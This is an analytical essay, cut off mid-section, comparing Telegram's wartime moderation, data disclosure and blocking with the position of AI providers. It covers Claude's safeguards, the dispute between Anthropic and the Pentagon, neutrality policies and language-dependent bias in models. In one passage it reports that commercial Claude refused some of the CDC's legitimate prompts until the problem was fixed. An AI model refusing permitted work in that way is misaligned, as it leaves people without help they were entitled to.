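# What Telegram's Conduct in Wartime Implies for the Responsibility of AI Providers

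## How Telegram and AI services work, and what governments at war want from them

Telegram is a messaging platform that carries private messages and public broadcasts. Pavel Durov and his brother Nikolai launched it in August 2013, and its developers now work from Dubai. The company says it has more than a billion active users. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, people on both sides have used Telegram to follow the war and keep in touch, and officials in each country accuse the other's secret services of organising sabotage through it. Durov faces criminal charges in France and Russia, and Ukraine's parliament is considering a bill to regulate such platforms.

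AI providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, have begun to face similar demands from governments and armies. How far Telegram's experience can guide them depends on what each kind of company can read, what it can take down and whom it can cut off.

### The parts of Telegram

An ordinary Telegram conversation is a "cloud chat". The app encrypts each message on its way to Telegram's servers, which store it so that users can see their whole history when they log in on another device. Telegram's *FAQ for the Technically Inclined* calls this client-server encryption. It protects messages from eavesdroppers on the network, but the company holds the keys. Telegram says that it splits those keys into parts, stores them apart from the data and spreads both over several countries, so that only courts in several jurisdictions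 could force it to give anything up. This hinders governments more than the company, whose servers must be able to decrypt a chat to deliver it to a new device.

Telegram's secret chats are end-to-end encrypted, which means that only the two devices in the chat hold the keys. Telegram therefore cannot read the messages, pick one out to delete, or give their text to a court. But users have to start a secret chat deliberately, and it stays on the devices where they started it.

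Telegram groups hold up to 200,000 members, and anyone can join a public one and read its past messages. A channel broadcasts posts to an unlimited number of subscribers. Posts carry the channel's name and picture instead of the author's, and a counter on each one shows how many people have seen it, including through forwarded copies. Neither groups nor channels have end-to-end encryption. EFF (2022), an American digital-rights organisation, had to clarify this in its own advice in the second week of the invasion, when many people in the region thought of Telegram as the "secure" app.

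Bots are programs that outside developers write and run. Users message a bot much as they would a contact, and what they type goes to its developer. Dev.ua, the Ukrainian technology site that published *Telegram became the main source of news for Ukrainians in 2025*, has also reported on a bot that Russians used to collect data about Ukrainians. Telegram can remove such a bot, but it can't remove the data the bot's developers already have.

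Telegram considers requests to remove channels, public groups, bots and sticker sets, but declines requests that concern private chats and private groups. It finds material through user reports and automated monitoring, and says on its moderation page that it has blocked about 24.8 million groups and channels so far in 2026. That total includes blocks made for any reason, so it does not show how Telegram treats material about the war. Closing an account is the only sanction that works everywhere in the service, including secret chats.

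### Reach in Russia and Ukraine

The Moscow Times' *FSB Issues Arrest Warrant for Pavel Durov for Aiding Terrorism* (2026) puts Telegram's users in Russia at about 90 million. More exact counts conflict. Digital Budget, cited in CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026), reports that the monthly audience on Android phones rose from 91 million in September 2025 to 114 million a year later, despite official blocking. CloudBuying, cited in Российская газета's *Две трети рекламодателей сохранят приоритет Telegram до конца года* (2026), reports that the monthly audience fell over a year from 90.8 to 75.7 million, and that daily reach fell from 55.3% to 28.7% of people aged 12 and over.

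The lower count seems closer to the truth. The higher count of 114 million Android users would be almost four-fifths of Russia's population, without counting iPhone users. Проскура (2026), in *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*, cites data from the research company Mediascope showing that Max, a Russian messenger the authorities promote, overtook Telegram in June 2026 with 86.2 million monthly users. Telegram's audience must therefore have been below that figure by Mediascope's measure. Ninety million is a reasonable estimate for the period before the blocking, but probably high for today.

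News reading on Telegram has fallen less than these totals suggest. The Levada Centre, an independent Russian pollster, found in March 2026 that 49% of Russians read Telegram news channels at least once a week, down from 53% a year earlier. Up to 80% of attempts to reach the service were failing at the time, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly half of Russians continue to use Telegram for news despite blocks* (2026).

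In November 2025 the polling company Ipsos found that 62% of people in Ukraine used Telegram as a source of news. Respondents could evidently name several sources, since 49% named television and 46% named YouTube, although dev.ua reported Telegram as their "main" source. Telegram's share was between 84% and 87% among people aged 18 to 34, and 30% among those over 65. In UNN's *VRU Committee supported the Telegram bill*, Mykola Kniazhytskyi, who co-wrote the Ukrainian bill, compares the 62% with 5% to 30% in EU countries. In a February 2026 survey by the Rating group, 76% of Ukrainians opposed a complete block of Telegram and 16% supported one, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians oppose blocking Telegram but support increased control over it* (2026).

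### How AI models reach their users

The best-known way to use a general-purpose model is a chat assistant, a website or app where a person types a request (a "prompt") and reads the reply. Businesses more often use a programming interface, which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. The provider then knows the business but often not the person using the business's software, who may not know which company supplies the model. Many assistants can also search the web. The provider's system runs a query and gives the model the pages it finds along with the user's question, and the model uses both to write its reply.

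In all these cases the model is normally hosted. It runs on servers that the provider or its partners control, so they can monitor, limit or withdraw access. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of such an open-weight model, and the company cannot recall it.

The commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, has three layers of protection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's August judgment in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Second, it runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and in some cases intervene. Third, customers agree to a usage policy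 that prohibits using Claude for certain purposes.

The layers weaken as the model moves away from the provider's own servers. US national security agencies use a separate version of Claude called Claude Gov. Judging by the facts the court treated as undisputed, it is a middle case between an ordinary hosted model and an open-weight one.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on military systems | An open-weight model |
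|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains it and can replace it | Anthropic trains it, but a deployed copy stays as it is | The developer trains it, and others can retrain their copies |
| Real-time safeguards | They detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | They record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to have any |
| Usage policy | A contract, with the safeguards behind it | A contract alone | A licence at most |
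| Cutting off a user | The provider can do it | Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed copy | Nobody can do it centrally |

Keeping its weights private therefore does not guarantee a company control over how its model is used. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts and has no technical way to enforce its own policy on the military's systems. It can still decline to supply the next model, since updating Claude means training a new model to replace the old one. The evidence for this came largely from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it could not interfere with military systems. The government had strong reason to contradict that evidence but offered none of its own that did so. The findings concern one provider and one customer, and other contracts may leave a provider with more access.

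### Four demands

States and armed groups that are parties to a conflict make four kinds of demand on these companies: to remove content, hand over data, provide them with services, and stop serving their opponents.

Telegram has more experience with demands to remove content than with any other kind. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) cited reports that Telegram had deleted more than 373,000 posts or channels in April 2025 alone at the request of Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, and added that it blocked at least ten channels devoted to open-source investigation in late June. Telegram says that it takes no part in politically motivated censorship, but without a breakdown of the 373,000 it is impossible to tell how many removals were political and how many concerned ordinary crime. The removals did not satisfy the Russian government, whose security service, the FSB, accuses Durov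 of leaving up material that Ukrainian intelligence used.

An AI provider given the same order has no post to delete, because the model generates the offending sentence when someone asks for it. The provider can retrain the model, filter its output or drop a website from its search results, but any of these is likely to block harmless answers too, or to miss the same claim in other words. Something similar happened at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

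States also want data. In 2018 a Russian court had Telegram blocked for a time because it had allegedly refused to give the security services its encryption keys, according to Amnesty International UK. Telegram's policy used to allow it to disclose a user's IP address and phone number only when a court order confirmed that the user was a terror suspect. In September 2024, a month after French police arrested Durov, Telegram extended this to suspects in any criminal case involving a breach of its terms. *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism* (Schneider, 2024) compares the old and new wording and notes that Telegram also dropped a statement that it had received no secret requests. The wider clause was still in force in August 2026, according to the copy of the policy archived by ConductAtlas.

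Telegram still maintains that it has disclosed "0 bytes of user messages" to anyone. This can be true even if it has disclosed phone numbers and IP addresses, because those are not messages. But it does little to protect an anonymous channel author in wartime, since a phone number can lead to a name and an IP address to a rough location. A provider that hosts a model and keeps its users' conversations can hand over the text itself. It has no conversations to hand over when somebody runs a copy of the model on a private machine. Anthropic likewise has none to hand over from Claude Gov, because it cannot see the prompts.

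Governments at war rarely had to demand service from Telegram, because a ministry or a brigade can open a channel as easily as a shopkeeper can, without asking the company. Soldiers still came to depend on it. Andriy Yermak, while head of Ukraine's presidential office, said that 80% of the military were firmly against a ban, according to a dev.ua headline. An AI model, however, can refuse a task, and a contract can forbid one, so an army that wants unrestricted use needs the provider's agreement. In January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, instructed that every department contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over this demand.

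When a company keeps serving people a state wants cut off, the state can try to block the service on its networks. Volunteers for OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, tested connections to Telegram on 547 Russian networks in March 2026. *Russia blocked Telegram*, by Xynou, reports that failures jumped on 20 March and stayed high, though Telegram still worked on some networks. Users can often get round such a block with a virtual private network, which disguises where a connection leads. A state can block a hosted AI model in the same way, or tell the provider to close an enemy army's accounts or refuse service to a whole country. These measures can't stop an enemy from running an open-weight model it has already downloaded.

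These are the main events up to the autumn of 2026:

- **April 2018:** Russia begins its first attempt to block Telegram.
- **24 February 2022:** Russia launches its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.
- **24 August 2024:** French police arrest Durov at Le Bourget airport near Paris.
- **23 September 2024:** Telegram widens the range of crimes for which it may disclose user data.
- **August 2025:** Russia restricts voice and video calls on Telegram and WhatsApp.
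- **27 February 2026:** President Trump orders US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.
- **20 March 2026:** Many Russian internet providers start blocking Telegram.
- **25 March 2026:** A committee of Ukraine's parliament backs the bill on platforms.
- **29 July 2026:** The FSB announces a warrant for Durov's arrest on a charge of aiding terrorism.
- **27 August 2026:** A US court rules that the government's measures against Anthropic were unlawful.

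### Carrying and composing

Telegram carries what its users write, while a language model composes its own answers. The model learns patterns from a very large body of text during training. When it receives a prompt, it calculates which fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. It generally does not look up a stored sentence. The user supplies the question, and the provider chooses the training, the safeguards and any standing instructions, but no person writes the reply, and the provider does not fully determine it. The parties to the Anthropic case agreed that models can give responses that depart from their developers' goals or repeat mistakes in their training data.

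Some features blur the distinction between passing on other people's text and producing new text. Telegram now offers AI translation and AI summaries of long channel posts, and in those features its own system produces the words subscribers read. An AI assistant passes on somebody else's text when it searches the web and quotes a news site. Most of what the two kinds of company do still fits one category or the other, and the difference affects how false information can be dealt with. A false report in a Telegram channel has a channel name, a posting time and a view count, and a moderator can find it and take it down. When an assistant gives a false answer, only one person may have read it, and the next person who asks will get a newly written answer.

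## What neutrality means for a company in a war

A company can call itself neutral because it serves both sides of a war or because it serves neither. The word comes from the law of war, where it describes a state that stays out of other states' fighting.

### The law of neutral states

Under article 8 of the Hague *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), a neutral state "is not called upon to forbid or restrict" belligerents' use of telegraph cables, telephone cables or radio equipment, whether the state or a private company owns them. If the state does restrict that use, article 9 requires it to apply the restriction impartially to both belligerents and to ensure that companies owning such equipment do the same.

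Article 9 mentions companies, but it makes their government responsible for them. The rule may well not cover Telegram, whose messages run over other companies' networks. If it did, the United Arab Emirates, where Telegram's developers work, would have to see that the company applied any restriction evenly. The convention also applies only between states that have joined it, and only if every belligerent has.

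Articles 16 to 18 cover private persons. A citizen of a neutral state who commits hostile acts against a belligerent, or enlists with its enemy, can no longer claim protection as a neutral. But selling supplies or lending money to one side does not count as favouring it, so long as the seller and the goods come from outside territory the other side owns or occupies. A neutral merchant could therefore supply one army and refuse the other, though few people today would call a technology company neutral if it did the same.

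### Three policies under one name

For a company, "neutrality" can mean impartiality (applying the same rules to every belligerent), non-intervention (leaving content and users alone, whatever the effect on the conflict) or non-alignment (refusing to serve any belligerent's war effort). Five imaginary platforms show how a company can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another.

| What the platform does | Impartial? | Non-intervening? | Non-aligned? |
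|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves every channel open, including both armies' | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deletes calls to kill civilians, whoever posts them, and keeps both armies as users | Yes | No | No |
| Closes both armies' accounts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serves neither army, but lets only one side's civilians post violent threats | No | No | Yes |
| Deletes nothing, but builds a tool for one army | No | Yes | No |

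An AI provider that supplies one country's armed forces is not non-aligned, even if it limits what they may do with its model, as Anthropic does.

None of the three policies guarantees equal effects. A ban on pictures of prisoners of war, even when applied to everyone, is a greater disadvantage to whichever army has taken more prisoners. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and concluded that neutrality of effect was impossible because any serious institution pushes the society around it in some direction. A company can promise fair procedures and honest aims, but it can't promise that its presence won't affect the course of a war.

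### The argument for leaving content up

Non-intervention is the policy most often associated with Telegram, and there is a serious argument for it:

1. In a war, a platform cannot verify what people post.
2. Removing posts or channels favours one side.
3. Civilians need the channels for information.
4. The platform should therefore leave content up.

Durov said in February 2022 that Telegram lacked the "physical ability to check all publications", according to Interfax's *Telegram may block Russian, Ukrainian channels due to dissemination of unverified info*. But a platform can check only the claims that spread furthest, with outside help, and it can enforce some rules, such as a ban on inciting murder, without finding out whether anything is true. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, works with two Ukrainian fact-checking organisations, according to CEDEM's *Non-Star Wars* (2022), a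 Ukrainian analysis of social media in armed conflict.

A defender of non-intervention can reply that platforms have intervened badly. CEDEM considers two organisations clearly too few for Ukraine. It also describes how platforms blocked the hashtags #Bucha and #Irpin, named after two towns near Kyiv, and removed thousands of posts containing evidence of war crimes because they supposedly broke the rules on showing violence. The platforms made that mistake without having to judge whether the posts were true. These failures justify great caution, but they don't make incitement harder to recognise.

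The claim that removal favours one side is weaker, because leaving everything up favours one side too. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work arguing that inaction helps whoever is already stronger, in conflicts between states as well as in domestic politics. On social media the stronger side may be the one with more money for information campaigns, which CEDEM says can recruit more fighters. If unequal effects count against removal, they count against inaction as well. Distrust of the moderators' motives is a better argument against removal. Its defenders might say that moderators may act on their sympathies or give in to a government, whereas a platform that leaves everything up has at least not picked a winner. Telegram's reported deletions at the Russian regulator's request give this distrust some basis.

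The need for information is the strongest part of the case. ARTICLE 19's *Clearing the Fog of War* (2024), a policy brief from a freedom-of-expression organisation, compares reliable information in a war to emergency aid, since it can keep people from walking into areas of active fighting. CEDEM reports that in the first months of the invasion, the Ukrainian authorities set up dozens of Telegram channels and bots for air-raid alerts and information about shelling and evacuations. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), Telegram became a critical way for independent and exiled Russian media to reach readers after Russia blocked many news websites.

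But civilians need accurate information, and a false evacuation route can kill them. A defender of neutrality can reply that a channel often mixes alerts with rumours, and that closing it removes both when people may have nowhere else to look. This is a good reason not to close a channel, and a stronger one not to close all of a country's channels, but it doesn't justify leaving up a post that gives a false route.

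The argument also omits the options between removing content and leaving it up, such as labelling a source, attaching a warning or no longer recommending a post. These measures have problems too. CEDEM suspects that labels on Russian state media merely help loyal readers find "their" sources. ARTICLE 19 wants companies to step up moderation in wartime without over-enforcing their rules, and to focus more on the systems that amplify content than on individual posts. The argument for non-intervention supports a similar approach, with a strong presumption against closing channels and a much weaker one against deleting posts.

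### Telegram and Meta in practice

On 27 February 2022, three days after the full-scale invasion began, Durov wrote that Telegram was increasingly becoming a source of unverified information about Ukraine. He said he would consider partly or completely restricting channels in the countries involved for the duration of the conflict if the situation escalated. He changed his mind the same day, after many users told him that Telegram was their only source of information, according to Interfax's *Telegram decides not to block Russian and Ukrainian channels*. He struck through his first message and again asked readers to double-check what they read, as The Jerusalem Post's *Amid Ukraine crisis, Telegram to not restrict channels* describes.

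The proposal and its withdrawal were equally impartial, since both applied to Russia and Ukraine alike, but they differed on whether Telegram would intervene. Durov had proposed restricting posts because Telegram could not check them, though the same fact can be used to argue for leaving them up. He withdrew the proposal because of civilians' needs. Telegram still restricted some content, and within a month it had blocked European users' access to Russian state media, according to Fortune (2022).

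A second test came on 28 April 2024, when three Ukrainian government bots disappeared from Telegram. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, security service and digital ministry used them mainly to collect information about Russian troops in occupied territory, according to The Kyiv Independent. The intelligence agency complained that the block went against Telegram's own rules and its management's public statements (Hlushchenko, 2024, *Telegram blocks number of official Ukrainian chatbots, Ukraine's Defence Intelligence says*). The bots were working again the next morning. A Telegram spokesperson blamed a "false positive" and gave no details (Court, 2024, *Reuters: Telegram says Ukrainian government chatbots mistakenly blocked*).

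If that explanation is right, the block was an error and isn't evidence of Telegram's policy. But according to Babel's *The chatbots of GUR, SBU and the Ministry of Digital Transformation*, Durov had said on 24 April that Apple wanted Telegram to block certain channels for iPhone users with Ukrainian SIM cards. Outside pressure could therefore also plausibly explain the block, and Telegram's brief statement did little to rule that out.

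The restoration is more informative because Telegram knowingly went back to carrying one army's intelligence work, so it was not non-aligned. Whether it was impartial depends on how it treats the other army's bots, since Russians also use fake Telegram bots to gather intelligence, according to CEDEM. Banning all such bots would be impartial, but it would probably hurt Ukraine more than Russia, because Ukrainian citizens live among the Russian troops that Ukraine wants to count.

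Meta openly departed from impartiality in March 2022. It temporarily allowed posts such as "death to the Russian invaders", which its rules would normally forbid, but still banned credible calls for violence against Russian civilians, according to its statement in a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. In some countries, including Ukraine and Poland, it also allowed calls for the deaths of the Russian and Belarusian presidents. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, defended the exception as protecting speech in "self-defense". *Meta says it doesn't allow calls for assassinating heads of state* (Fung, 2022) reports that within days he withdrew the part about heads of state and added that the exception never condoned violence against Russians in general.

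Russia opened a criminal case, and on 21 March a Moscow court banned Facebook and Instagram and designated Meta "extremist", according to DW's *Russia bans 'extremist' Facebook and Instagram* (2022). Besides the permitted calls to violence, *Court decision on "extremism" of Facebook and Instagram* (Richter, 2022) lists as grounds Meta's treatment of Russian state media, its failure to remove posts the regulator considered illegal, and false information about the war. The court spared WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, because it "lacks functions on public dissemination of information". Russia had already moved to block Facebook and Instagram before the ruling, so the permitted calls to violence can't by themselves explain why Meta lost those platforms in Russia.

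Human rights activists disagreed about the exception. Some strongly opposed allowing any calls for violence, while many organisations praised the change but wanted it extended to every region in conflict. CEDEM points out that an army defending its country and an army invading it are doing legally different things, even when both ask for donations in the same words. It also found that identical rules did serious harm to Ukrainians. Meta treated common wartime insults for Russians as hate speech and blocked Ukrainian accounts on a huge scale.

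That last demand would restore impartiality in a different form. The rule would allow people under invasion to express violent anger at the invading soldiers in any war. The company would treat the two sides of a war differently but all invaded peoples alike. It would have to decide who had invaded whom, which was easy in Ukraine in 2022 but would be much harder in many civil wars.

Telegram escaped a ban in 2022 even though it had also restricted Russian state media in Europe. Fortune suggests the Kremlin found the service too useful to give up. Russia has since blocked it and charged Durov, so being useful to both sides did not protect the company for long.

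### When the company's system writes the answer

A platform can choose not to intervene by leaving a user's post where it is, but an AI provider has no equivalent option. If the provider gives its model no guidance about a disputed territory, the model will still produce an answer based on whatever data it learned from or happens to use.

Ivan Dobrovolsky, a software engineer, asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to make an interactive map of Europe, and all three showed Crimea as Russian. *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian* traces this to Natural Earth, a free geographic database that draws borders according to who controls the land but records Russia in a field named for sovereignty. AI coding tools use popular mapping packages that rely on this database. Dobrovolsky also blames the text that models learn from, but of the 34.1 million documents mentioning Crimea that he searched in one large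 training set, only 2.61% tied it to a Russian address, so the database is a better explanation for the maps. The companies' products drew that border even though probably nobody at the companies chose it.

Fisher and colleagues argue more broadly that AI cannot be politically neutral, in the sense of not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that every position on a political question is itself political, including a moderate one, and that even the ideal of neutrality favours values such as tolerance. There are also technical obstacles, since training data and the people who rate a model's answers have biases. And because replies are generated partly by chance, a model that is balanced on average could still give a slanted reply.

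This argument is convincing against neutrality between all viewpoints, but weaker against impartiality, which requires only that a company apply the same standards to each belligerent. A judge who applies the same law to both parties is impartial, even though she is committed to that law and may rule against the same party every time. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow for approximations of neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

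One of these approximations, uniform neutrality, suits wartime questions well. It is written as M(*x* | *K*) ≈ M(*x* | *L*), where M is the model, *x* is the question, and *K* and *L* are two sets of facts about the user, such as location. The answer should stay about the same when only those facts change, but this condition doesn't test whether the answer is good.

Language models have fallen short of neutrality when the user's language changes. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) collected multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories in the languages of the countries claiming them. In many cases a model's answer depended on the language, and changes to the prompt could alter the results.

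Newer models still vary. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages. Chupilkin wrote ten pairs of statements about the war, with one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian statement in each. One pair based Russia's claim to Crimea on historical ties and Ukraine's on its internationally recognised borders. Each model scored its agreement with each statement ten times in each language, for 67,200 scores in total. Chupilkin then subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, so −100 would mean complete agreement with the Ukrainian side and +100 complete agreement with the Russian side.

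The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The balance was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −45.0 in Russian, −42.7 in Mandarin and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Countries whose languages drew more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 between balance and aid). Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data, but he did not trace any. Some of the variation may come from the translations, which software produced and checked. He also measured agreement with ready-made statements, so the models might vary more or less between languages when they answer in their own words.

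An impartial provider should worry about the 25.5-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian, because people who asked about the same statements got different assessments. A balance of zero should not be the goal, since a model could reach it by agreeing equally that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO and that Ukraine was justified in seeking to join.

Non-alignment carries over to AI providers most easily, because it concerns who uses a model and for what purpose more than how answers are worded. A provider can refuse to let any army plan operations with its hosted model, but it doesn't join a war effort by telling a schoolteacher where a border lies. So for most questions about a war, impartiality is the sense of neutrality that matters, and the provider still has to choose a policy for wording impartial answers.

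### Two questions, four policies

These are the answers that four possible policies might produce.

| Policy | "Whose is Crimea?" | "Who struck the hospital?" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from international law | Ukraine's, though Russia has controlled it since 2014 | The law protects hospitals, but it does not identify who fired |
| Report both sides | Ukraine claims it under its recognised borders, and Russia claims it under the 2014 referendum | Each army blames the other, for these reasons |
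| Refuse | No answer | No answer |
| Follow the user's country | Ukraine's in Kyiv, Russia's in Moscow | The other side, whichever side the user is on |

International law is a good standard for answering questions about Crimea's status. In March 2014 the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity and declared that the referendum held in Crimea had "no validity". *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) quotes that resolution and found that ChatGPT's answer at the time depended on how the question was worded. One reply called Crimea's sovereignty a matter of international dispute, and another said that Crimea belonged to Ukraine under international law. A provider that answers from the law can apply one standard to every annexed territory, including those its own government would rather not discuss. The Russian government will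 still call the answer biased. The answer should also mention who controls the peninsula, because people planning to travel there need to know which country's border guards they will meet.

Reporting both sides can mislead even when every sentence is accurate. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which used an AI model to compare state media coverage, found that Russian outlets report that 96.77% of voters supported joining Russia, while Ukrainian outlets treat the referendum as a violation of international law. A model that gave only these two accounts would leave out the UN General Assembly's judgement of the vote. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting unequal claims as equals can mislead people about how credible each claim is. In their tests, the now outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, although they wanted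 a direct answer.

Refusing to answer is impartial only if everyone gets the same refusal. In July 2026 Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) asked five chatbots which country or leader had started the war. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, replied in Russian that it was best to remain silent. When told to respond in English, it answered "Russia". That was one exchange on a free account. The Kyiv Independent reported a larger test in which Alice refused 86% of questions in English and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers. Even consistent refusal has limits when someone asks for a map, because the software has to draw the border somewhere, if only as a dotted line.

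Following the user's country resembles what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality, in which a system mirrors each user's own leaning. It has some appeal as a way of respecting users and would spare a provider many complaints. But it is circular for Crimea, because the provider must first decide which country a user is in when that user is in Simferopol, the peninsula's capital. Models built for single countries could also give people in different countries different answers, even if no provider adopted this policy. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, warns that such models could leave people without shared standards for establishing facts.

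The answer to the question about the hospital depends on evidence. An attack on a hospital may be a crime under international law, but somebody has to find out whose weapon hit it. In the first hours, the best policy is probably to report both sides' claims, with the basis for each, and to state that nobody has established the cause. Refusing to answer would withhold even that information. If investigators later identify the weapon and where it came from, the answer should change, because a model that kept giving both accounts equal space would help whichever side had lied. Adopting the position of the user's country is hardest to defend here, since the weapon's origin doesn't depend on whether the user lives in Kyiv or Moscow.

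How a model attributes a claim can also slant its answer. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025), a study of reporting on Israel and Gaza, counts "according to Hamas run health ministry" as a phrase that casts doubt on a death toll. A reader may need to know that a belligerent runs the ministry, but a model that identifies one side's officials this way should do the same for the other's. It also shouldn't write that one army "said" and the other "claimed" when neither has offered proof.

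A provider can test for this by swapping the names of the two armies, keeping the evidence the same, and comparing the answers. *BIPOLAR* (2025) proposes a more systematic version that uses artificial statements about conflict events, varies who acts and who is acted upon, and checks whether the model's responses are symmetrical. A model fails the test if, on identical evidence, it calls a strike "alleged" when one army is accused and "confirmed" when the other is, regardless of what actually happened at the hospital.

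## False claims in wartime: passing them on and producing them

After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets and accounts blamed Ukraine for the damage, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. Companies can spread false claims in four ways. A company hosts a claim when it stores a post containing the claim and shows it to anyone who opens it. It recommends the claim when its system selects the post for people, as a search engine does by ranking it near the top. An AI assistant repeats the claim when it finds the post online and relies on it in an answer. An assistant originates a false claim when its answer includes one that no source supplied.

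| Act | Example | What the company can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | A channel posts that Ukraine shelled the monastery | Delete or label the post, or close the channel |
| Recommending | A search engine puts the post on its first page | Rank the post lower or leave it out |
| Repeating | A chatbot explains why Ukraine shelled the monastery and cites the post | Exclude the source, or train the model to check it |
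| Originating | A chatbot's answer places footage of the monastery in another country | Retrain the model, or have it decline such questions |

The company contributes more to the falsehood in each row than in the one above, but the harm doesn't necessarily grow in the same order. A hosted post can reach millions of people, while an invented detail in a private chat may reach one.

A chatbot can also pass on a false claim and produce one in the same answer. If a reader asks whether a fake video is real and the chatbot wrongly says yes, it repeats the claim made by the person who posted the video and adds its own false claim that the video has passed a check.

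### What Telegram carries and what it blocks

Telegram mostly hosts what its users post. A forwarded post normally records the channel it came from, so researchers can follow a claim from one channel to the next. Solopova (2026), in *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels*, collected posts from a hand-picked set of channels, mapped which channels forwarded from which, and matched the messages against 380 pro-Russian false narratives. Such a map can show the route a claim took, but not whether anyone planned it. *TeleTwin* (2026), which proposes a simulated Telegram for testing detection methods, points out that studies of real channels cannot establish with certainty which are coordinated.

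CREST's *Moderation of terrorist content since October 7th* covers only the official propaganda of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad after their attack on Israel in October 2023. Researchers followed 15 channels on three platforms and collected 2,932 posts. Telegram and the websites of the two groups and their ally Hezbollah carried 99.52% of them. The researchers had started from channels they already knew to be prolific, which partly explains the high share. More usefully, they found that the groups hardly changed their methods in the following months, whereas Islamic State and al-Qaeda had moved elsewhere when platforms put pressure on them. Neither CREST nor Solopova tried to measure what share of all war posts on Telegram is false.

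Telegram's own figures don't help with that either. *Durov deems GTA 6 less realistic as crime gangs don't use Telegram* (Ancell, 2026) reports that the company blocked 43.5 million groups and channels in 2025, while *Telegram blocked over 44 million groups and channels in 2025* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) cites company statistics that put the number at 44,085,169. The counter for 2026 has since reached 30,862,644. Telegram gives separate totals for only two categories, child sexual abuse material (502,420 blocks) and terrorism (200,625), which together make up 2.3% of the 2026 total. It gives only general examples of what else it removes, such as incitement to violence and trade in illegal goods, and has no category for false claims.

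The totals also leave out how many people each blocked channel reached, which country or language it served, and whether its owner opened a new one the next day. A fraudulent shop with ten members counts as much as a war channel with a million subscribers. *TeleTwin* describes Telegram's moderation as "near-absent", although the company blocks about 120,000 groups and channels a day. Both can be true, because most of those blocks may have nothing to do with war or politics. heise online's *Telegram blocks one million groups and channels per month* noted that the daily number rose sharply at the end of August 2024, just after French police arrested Durov. Telegram had introduced new AI moderation tools early that year, but the timing makes the arrest the more likely trigger.

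The best-documented cases of wartime blocking on Telegram depended on who was speaking and where the reader was. On 13 October 2023 Durov declined to remove Hamas's channels because that would "destroy this source of information". He had given much the same reason for leaving Ukrainian and Russian channels open in 2022. Later that month Telegram hid the main channel of Hamas's military wing, which had more than 700,000 followers, from people using its iPhone app or the version in Google's app store. *Messaging app Telegram restricts access to some Hamas-run channels* (Duffy and Fung) reports that it hid another Hamas channel only on iPhones. The notice shown to Android users mentioned Google's store, which suggests that Telegram was following the store's rules. CREST found that Telegram removed the military wing's official channels altogether only in December.

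Telegram blocked some Russian state media in the EU in the first weeks of the full-scale invasion. But in September 2024 Nazari's *European Union*, a report for the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, found that users there could still open 26 official channels of sanctioned outlets and 11 channels of sanctioned individuals. Fifteen of the 18 outlets then on the EU's list had at least one accessible channel. On 29 December 2024 the channels of RIA Novosti, Izvestia, NTV and several others became unavailable in countries including France, Poland and Italy, and Moscow promised to retaliate, according to Fortune's *Kremlin threatens retaliation* (2024). Users saw a notice that the channel had "violated local laws". The Record's *Telegram blocks Russian state media channels in several EU countries* reports that neither Telegram nor European officials publicly acknowledged the block.

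In these cases, Telegram never had to decide whether a particular post was true. A host can avoid that decision by sorting channels by owner, but an assistant can't avoid it when answering a factual question.

### Pictures from the first hours

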